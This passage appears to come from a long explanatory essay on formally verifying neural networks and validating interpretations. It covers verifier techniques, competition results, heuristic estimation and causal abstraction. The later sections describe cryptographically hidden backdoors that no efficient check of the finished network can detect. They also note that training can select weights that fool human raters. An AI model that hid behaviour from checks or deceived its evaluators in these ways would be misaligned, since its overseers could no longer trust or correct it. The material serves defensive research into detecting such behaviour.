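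### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Current verifiers get better bounds by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ for one neuron and $(1-x)/2$ for the other. When the verifier adds them, $x$ cancels and the total is 1. This proves the specification without any splitting.

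Straight-line bounds aren't always exact. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ outputs 0 until $x$ reaches 0, then rises to ½ and stays there. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the best upper bound from the lines is ¾, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$. Splitting the range once, at $x = 0$, gives the exact maximum of ½, even though both neurons were undecided before the split. On the left, both neurons are off and the output is 0. On the right, the first neuron is simply $x$, and choosing $\alpha = 1$ for the other gives an upper bound of $x - (x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$.

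This combination of bounds and splits is called bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the specification. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the region, or splits on whether one neuron is on or off, and tries again on each part. Whenever a bound settles a part, the verifier skips all the cases inside it. If ten rounds of splitting settle every part, the verifier works through about a thousand cases instead of $10^{15}$.

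The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to make the bounds as tight as possible, and uses a second set of adjustable numbers, $\beta$, to include the splits made so far in the bounds. It runs thousands of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors. Bound propagation alone is sound and fast but incomplete. Adding branch-and-bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, but the running time can then grow exponentially.

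### What verifiers have proved

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and uses five measurements to score five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right". Proving one rule about distant aircraft for 41 of the networks took about four and a half days of computing in total, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. Across all the rules, it never nested more than 69 splits, well below the number that 300 neurons would allow.

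Verifying these networks is now routine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about them, with less than two minutes for each. Part of the improvement comes from better hardware. The competition, which began in 2020, runs every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner.

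| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3-SAT puzzles written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | The puzzle has no solution | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight pixel changes don't change the label | 125 | 0 | 75 |
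| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to one pixel, several or all | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN also settled all 21 questions about the competition's image generators, which have up to 68 million parameters but input regions of only five dimensions.

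Three of the verifiers easily handled even the 3-SAT networks, which come straight from the hardness proof. The 3-SAT puzzles were random and had at most 100 variables, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem predicts little about networks of a given size.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network computes its function. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing exactly the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

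For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the people who set the questions removed any that simple linear bounds could settle. For the transformers, they also removed the pictures for which an attack had found a counterexample. The shares in the table are therefore not estimates for typical pictures.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). On the CIFAR-100 classifiers it settled 160 of 200 questions, up from 129 the year before, though the images may have differed. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without any splitting, proved 544 specifications in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Finding counterexamples was much easier, and the simple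 entry found 1,007 to α,β-CROWN's 1,182.

Large numbers of proofs still take a lot of computation. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Each question had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. For one network, 14% of the questions timed out.

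Most of these proofs are also local. A robustness proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers every slight change to that photograph, but another photograph needs its own proof. Katz and colleagues tried to prove the more general property that any two nearby inputs give similar outputs. This requires analyzing two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of neurons, and they succeeded only on small networks. For small control systems, verifiers can now check a property over every possible state within fixed limits. One set of questions in the competition concerns 12 networks, each with at most a few thousand parameters, that are meant to certify that a controller keeps a system safe. α,β-CROWN proved the required property for six of the networks and refuted it for the other six.

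### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are far smaller than any transformer in commercial use. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They were deliberately made small, and the usual rescaling step was replaced with one that is easier to verify. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies computed values by one another and passes them through a curved function, whereas a ReLU network only takes weighted sums and sets negative values to zero.

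No verifier can yet handle a complete language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the error of replacement networks for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but had to work one layer at a time. They built each layer's input region from activations observed for reworded sentences. This region is not guaranteed to contain everything the earlier layers could produce, so the results for separate layers do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

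A proof for one pass through a language model would cover only one token. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Bounds that loosen a little in every layer would have to stay tight enough to be useful through all thousand passes. So far, this is a practical obstacle. In less than a decade, verifiers went from handling 300 neurons to resolving some questions about a network with 138 million parameters, but mostly for small input regions and architectures much simpler than a language model's.

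### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2025, each question in one set of 50 had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the false statements, respectively. In 2026, the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported verdict for α,β-CROWN in the main track, 94 for NeuralSAT, and 955 for an unfinished new tool with a late bug.

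Rounding causes a subtler problem. In 2025 a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results conflict on at least 19 questions. The organisers counted none of NNV's proofs as wrong when they required a counterexample to break the specification exactly on their own machine, but 19 when they allowed a margin of one in a million. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, and Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, which no computer uses when it runs a network. Such proofs apply to an idealised version of the network. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding errors in their bounds, so this gap is an engineering problem.

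### Writing the specification

Robustness for images is easy to write as a formula because pixels are numbers, and the difference between two pictures is easy to measure. Text has no such measure. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

The competition problem closest to honesty shows how people get around this. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. Marco Casadio and colleagues took questions asking whether a chatbot is human from an existing dataset, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box that contains all its versions. The specification requires a small classifier to recognise every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

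This formula is exact, but it differs from the original aim in three ways. Some rewordings that nobody generated will fall outside the box. Most points inside the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be anything a user could type. The classifier only recognises the question, so a proof about it doesn't cover the chatbot's answer.

Engineers can get a specification wrong even when the subject is simple. One ACAS Xu rule was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers then judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the system is designed to favour repeating its previous advice, which the rule hadn't allowed for.

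Nobody has written a formula of this kind for honesty or good intent. An honest model is, roughly, one that doesn't assert what it believes to be false. A formula for correct answers to sums is easy to write, but it wouldn't define honesty, because an honest model can make mistakes and a dishonest one can answer correctly when that suits its purposes. A formula for honesty would have to refer to the model's beliefs, so it would depend on a mechanistic claim about which internal features count as beliefs. Good intent is even harder to formalize because it concerns effects on people, and the network has no variables for those.

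Part of this gap is practical. The competition's standard specification language could not express properties involving more than one network until a new version was released in 2026. Developers can also use a second network to define a concept that they can't write as a formula. For example, the competition's image generators are supposed to draw a car at a requested distance. No formula defines "a car 20 metres away" in terms of pixels, so the verifier analyses the generator together with a second network that estimates the distance, and proves that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A developer could similarly train a model to score answers for honesty and try to prove that the score never falls below some level. But the proof would count any dishonest answer that the scoring model rated highly as honest, and a proof about all inputs would include many that are unlike anything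 in the scoring model's training data.

There is also a mild limit in principle. Nobody can prove that a formula matches an informal idea, because a proof needs a formal statement on both sides. The same limit applies to bridges and computer chips, and engineers manage by comparing the formula with particular cases until they stop finding mismatches. That method worked for ACAS Xu because experts could agree on whether a given piece of advice was acceptable. For honesty, the most important cases are those where a model's answer differs from its belief, and researchers can't yet identify them reliably. People lack both an agreed definition of honesty and a dependable way to test one, though no theorem rules out a good formula.

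### Do AI provers change the cost?

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a small program can check line by line, but so far their clearest effect on network verification is to make the tools easier to build. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. In the main track it settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong verdicts. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques. It is good evidence that AI can make expert engineering much less work, but it doesn't show that the proofs have become shorter.

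AI could also look for proofs directly. Current verifiers apply the same routine to every network, but a mathematician looking at the two-neuron example would notice that $y = |x|$ and not need the routine. An AI system might find similar shortcuts in a larger network, such as a symmetry or a pair of neurons that are never on together, and use them to settle thousands of cases at once. The AI wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because the small program would check its proof. When most verifiers in the competition find no counterexample, they give only a verdict, without a proof. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, which would also remove most of the risk from bugs.

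Better provers can't make every proof short. A counterexample is always easy to write down, but a proof that none exists may be very long. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from co-NP, which would mean that in any given proof system, some networks meet their specification but have no proof of feasible length. An AI prover would fail on those networks however capable it was. It could still succeed on the networks people use, if those have enough structure for short proofs to exist.

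AI systems can also draft specifications and search for cases where a formula does not match its purpose. A modern verifier would need only minutes to find the 35 networks that broke the ACAS Xu rule. But to see that the rule was at fault, someone had to know why the system repeats its advice, and neither the formula nor the weights contained that information.

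## Are trained networks as hard to check as the worst case?

The proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete uses networks built to encode logic puzzles. Developers train their networks instead, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard trained networks are to check.

Trained networks might be easier to check than the worst case. Almost every setting of the weights gives a network that is useless at recognising photographs, so one that recognises them well is very unusual, and whatever makes it unusual might also help a verifier. But training rewards good outputs, so a tangled way of producing them does as well as a tidy one.

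### Shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such help in very small transformers. They trained 151 models, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can find a model's true accuracy by running it on all of them. The researchers can then compare this with the accuracy that a cleverer proof guarantees.

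The researchers worked out how one model does the task and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The model's single attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of one, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the input contains 52 and 40, the 52 gets nearly three million times the weight of the 40. If it contains one 52 and three 51s, the 52 gets only slightly more than half the total weight, which leaves much less room for error.

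This account of the mechanism led to shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, the model must be right on 17, 40, 52, 23 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 23, contains 52, and uses at most one of 17 and 40. A proof can therefore skip all sequences with four different numbers. Even shorter proofs treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

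| Proof | What it uses about the model | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Attention averages, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a refinement for adding bounds | The same | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

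The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points weaker. It also covers the whole range of inputs, whereas most of the robustness proofs in the verification competition each cover only inputs close to a single image.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the mechanism. Faithfulness also mattered, as proofs that treat attention as depending only on size gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, and cites papers from 2024 and 2025 that used the method after Gross's team.

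Even on a model this small, the method can produce error bounds too loose to guarantee anything. The model computes its attention weights by multiplying several matrices together. Replacing their product with a simpler matrix causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. A large model has many more places where they could build up than a one-layer transformer.

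### Estimates in place of proofs

Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which would make the total error 100. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be around 1. Someone who understands the network's parts but can't prove that their errors are independent can either guarantee that the total is at most 100, which is too loose to be useful, or make a good guess that it is around 1.

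The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to make such guesses systematic. A heuristic argument starts from default assumptions, such as that two events are independent unless someone has given a reason to think otherwise. It produces an estimate, which changes when someone finds a consideration the assumptions missed.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte et al., 2025) gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and nothing about the model suggests a connection between them, so the estimated chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Testers would need about $10^{18}$ runs to measure that directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. If someone then notices that the second condition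 holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$, which means the first estimate was a million times too low.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an ARC post, illustrates the difference between a proof and a heuristic argument with an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a second neuron. A proof that the second neuron responds to curves must first rule out any third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic argument can assume there is no such neuron until someone points one out.

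ARC doesn't expect people to read these arguments. Neyman and colleagues say that an explanation of a network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to calculate an estimate. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for partial explanations that a person can follow.

### Does an explanation always exist?

Heuristic arguments work only if there are reasons to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

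The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never send two inputs to the same output. A reversible circuit on 30 bits therefore shuffles the $2^{30}$ possible strings of 30 zeros and ones. Of these strings, $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) end in ten zeros. In a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going to a string that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none of them does is roughly

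$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1{,}048{,}576} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

If a randomly drawn circuit never turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten zeros, this calls for an explanation. There may be a simple one. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

For a circuit on $3n$ bits, let $P$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

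1. For every circuit with property $P$, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that the verifier accepts.

A 30-bit circuit doesn't need such a verifier, because a computer can try all million relevant inputs. In an ordinary random 300-bit circuit, an enormous number of inputs still violate $P$, but they make up only about one in $10^{30}$ of the relevant inputs. Testing would almost certainly find none, so it couldn't distinguish that circuit from one with property $P$.

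Luck also stops being a possible explanation as circuits grow. At 30 bits, ARC's recipe for random circuits can produce more than $10^{4600}$ circuits, so some would have the property by chance even if the probability for each is only $10^{-445}$. At 60 bits, it can produce fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits, and the probability for each is about $10^{-455{,}000}$, so any circuit that has the property almost certainly has some special structure.

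If the 99% in the second condition were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which ARC's researchers don't believe. The weaker condition lets the verifier accept some circuits that don't have the property. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other twenty. Only 1,024 cases then matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating $P$, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property. The verifier has to accept all such circuits with the property. If it accepts them because the first ten bits never change, it will also accept the circuits of this kind that lack the property.

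Opinion on the conjecture is divided. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One commenter argues that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC accepts this for unsurprising facts, but replies that the conjecture covers only facts too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit. ARC also looked at small circuits with the property and found the reason obvious from the circuit each time, though this is weak evidence about large circuits. An analogous claim about counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true, but ARC thought the setting too simple for the result to be much evidence for the conjecture.

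The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The surprising property in their version is that, for every input in a given set, at least one of the network's outputs is not negative. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly unrelated, because otherwise an odd pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence. Deep random networks with ordinary ReLU neurons are unsuitable because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent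 if the neurons' function is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU meets this condition.

Dunbar and Aaronson argue that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure behind. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Even if it is true, a large practical gap would remain, because the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

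### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's main results so far are about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a random network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and how they depart from a normal distribution. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of this method were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

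The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,700 sample runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of compute would usually produce no such event. An estimator this good for a deployed model would save testers millions of trials.

But a trained network's weights aren't random, and the structure that training gives them can make the default assumptions wrong. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may become less accurate once training begins, and they expect an estimator for trained networks to need information about how training went.

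There is less evidence from trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still. ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted. In June 2026, one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure has to be found and used.

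ARC's broader hope is the matching sampling principle: for any network, given suitable advice about its structure, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the estimator never assumes that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. ARC's researchers hoped to avoid needing a definition by looking for estimators that strictly beat sampling, a goal that AI systems could pursue without knowing what "mechanistic" means. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof checker Lean, showing that beating sampling in this sense is not always possible. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle,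 but it leaves ARC without a formal test for the kind of argument it wants.

So trained networks can have structure that shortens proofs, as the models that find the largest number do, but nobody has shown that large networks have enough of it.

### When the trainer is dishonest

So far we have assumed that the network came from ordinary training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a network hidden behaviour that no efficient check of the finished network will find. This is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness because the trainer can deliberately produce a network that is hard to check, whereas NP-completeness implies only that such networks exist.

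The no-coincidence conjecture wouldn't help much, even if it is true. Its second condition limits the verifier's mistakes only on random circuits, and a dishonest designer doesn't have to pick a circuit at random. The designer could choose a scrambled circuit that leaves ten bits unchanged and lacks the property, then submit an explanation that the verifier accepts.

Christiano and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can detect the trigger for a backdoor. In their setting, an attacker changes a function's output on one secret input, the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input and has to judge whether the input is a trigger. This is easier than finding the trigger in advance, because the defender only has to recognise it when it arrives.

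One defence is to learn the function again. The defender runs the suspect function on many ordinary inputs and trains a new function on the results. The trigger is so rare that it almost certainly isn't among those inputs, so the new function should behave like the unaltered one. If the new function and the suspect one disagree on an incoming input, the defender treats that input as a trigger.

This works only if the functions are simple enough to learn from examples, and only if the trigger is random. A learned function is right about most inputs, so it is probably right about a random one. Christiano and colleagues build the random trigger into their definition, but a real attacker can choose the trigger and might pick a strange input on which the learned function is unreliable.

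They find that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited. With realistic limits, it is strictly easier, so a defender can protect some kinds of function that can't be learned efficiently. Defence becomes impossible once the functions are rich enough for someone to disguise how they work. General neural networks are that rich, because a network can imitate any circuit of logic gates with only a modest increase in size. A defender might do better with a narrower class of networks, but would need to know that the attacker had stayed within it.

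### Who has to be trusted

A sound proof requires no trust in the trainer. If a network has hidden behaviour that violates the specification, no valid proof exists that the network meets the specification, however well the trainer has hidden the behaviour. A buyer could ask the trainer for a proof, check it with a small program, and refuse any network that comes without one. The buyer would still have to trust the checking program and the specification, and make sure that the network in use is the one in the proof. However, even honest trainers can't produce such proofs for large models.

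How far a heuristic argument can be trusted depends heavily on who looked for reasons to revise it. A dishonest trainer could present the three one-in-a-million conditions as independent and omit the link between them. The buyer would need someone other than the trainer to search for missing connections, and that search may be infeasible if the trainer deliberately hid them.

*A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone has disguised a network's workings with cryptography. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training puts it into the weights, and to use the record as advice for the estimator. This requires trusting whoever keeps the record. A developer can keep its own, but a regulator who receives only the weights has to rely on the developer's account or supervise the training. The method also requires trusting the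 people who supply the training data, since they could plant behaviour without the developer's knowledge.

An honest trainer can also end up with a misleading network. Training selects weights that produce outputs people rate highly, and *A Mike's-Eye View* warns that these may include weights that fool them. The post therefore treats data and models differently. We can safely use samples to estimate how often people ask for homework help, because nothing has optimised those requests to deceive anyone, but good behaviour in samples from a model is weaker evidence. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything as hard to detect as deliberate cryptographic concealment. A developer who controls the whole training process therefore has a better chance of verifying a network than the theorems about dishonest trainers suggest, though no method yet turns this advantage into a guarantee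 for a large model.

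## How could anyone know that an interpretation is the right one?

Suppose a developer trains a network honestly, and a researcher with full access to it claims to have found out how it works. Other researchers can test the claim by removing parts of the network or changing its activations. The claim could pass every test and still be wrong, because a different explanation might pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence rules out every other explanation.

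### Two readings of the same neurons

A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR ("exclusive or"):

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac12), \qquad \text{output} = 3u - 4v.$$

| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
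| One is 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR computes whether at least one input is 1 ("or") and whether both are 1 ("and"), then outputs 1 if "or" is true and "and" is false. A researcher might conclude that $u$ computes "or" and $v$ computes "and", counting $u$ as true above ½ and $v$ as true above 1. A second researcher might conclude the opposite, counting $u$ as true only above 1½ and $v$ as true above ¼. Both interpretations fit all four possible inputs. The researchers have seen every activation the network can produce, and they still can't tell which neuron computes "or".

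They can settle it by intervening. They run the network on two zeros but set $u$ to 2, its value for two ones. If $u$ is "or", this turns "or" on and leaves "and" off, so the output should be true. If $u$ is "and", the output should be false. The network outputs 6, so if any output above ½ counts as true, the first researcher is right.

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace an activation with one from another input, and they score an explanation by how often it predicts the result. The three values of $u$ and the three values of $v$ can be combined in nine ways. The first reading is right about all nine, while the second is right only about the three that occur without swapping.

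### Counting the explanations that pass

Interventions don't always narrow the candidate explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They tried two common interpretation strategies on their main example, a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

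One strategy is to find the circuit that does a computation before interpreting it. Researchers who tried this listed every circuit in a network and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such that each gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. A circuit had about 536 such readings on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

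The other strategy starts from an algorithm. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps, scoring each placement with interchange interventions. Both algorithms had placements with perfect scores, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

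Some of these rivals probably exist only because the network has redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Deleting one node doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Three circuits therefore pass the deletion test: A alone, B alone, and both together. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out B alone, since A would have no effect if B were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. A stricter test might similarly rule out many of the 85 XOR circuits. But the 159 placements had already passed interchange interventions, so researchers would need another kind of evidence to choose among them.

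### Rival explanations in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search a small part of one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

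These subsets aren't necessarily rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and each subset may have contributed enough to change the answer. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was higher), which fits this interpretation. Even so, showing that a group of neurons changes the answer doesn't show that it is the only group that could.

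Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without having the role it seems to have. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference. The answer depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

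Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they set up the same tool differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit-finding software on GPT-2 with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. About half the combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that mattered most, as a company might do to document its system for a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. Early layers mattered most in about 48% of the statements, and late layers in 44%.

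Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. The circuits had to meet different measures of success, so some of them answered different questions. Using one measure throughout lowered the disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they involved, it fell to 27%, and the circuits were then more consistent than random ones. The study covers a single model and task, but it suggests that standardising the tools would reduce the disagreement and still leave more than one possible answer.

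### When the map does all the work

The most developed account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm is causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm abstracts a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations $h$. They then treat part of the result as the variable:

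$$\varphi(h) = (z, r),$$

where $z$ stands for the variable and $r$ is everything else. To intervene, they take $z^*$ from another input, keep $r$, and run the rest of the network from the activations $\varphi^{-1}(z^*, r)$.

The maps in most studies are linear and amount to a rotation, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect match for any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use activations obtained by running the network on other inputs, and it has five premises:

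1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network's answers are the same as the algorithm's.

The map can act as a giant lookup table. Because different inputs give different activations, $\varphi$ can identify the input from $h$, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in $z$. After a swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ receives a combination that the network may never have produced. It can compute the algorithm's output for that combination and return activations that lead to that output, which the third premise guarantees exist. The network only needs to give different inputs different activations and be able to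 produce every answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a suitable mapping, every ordinary physical system carries out every finite computation, and the theorem is a similar result about networks.

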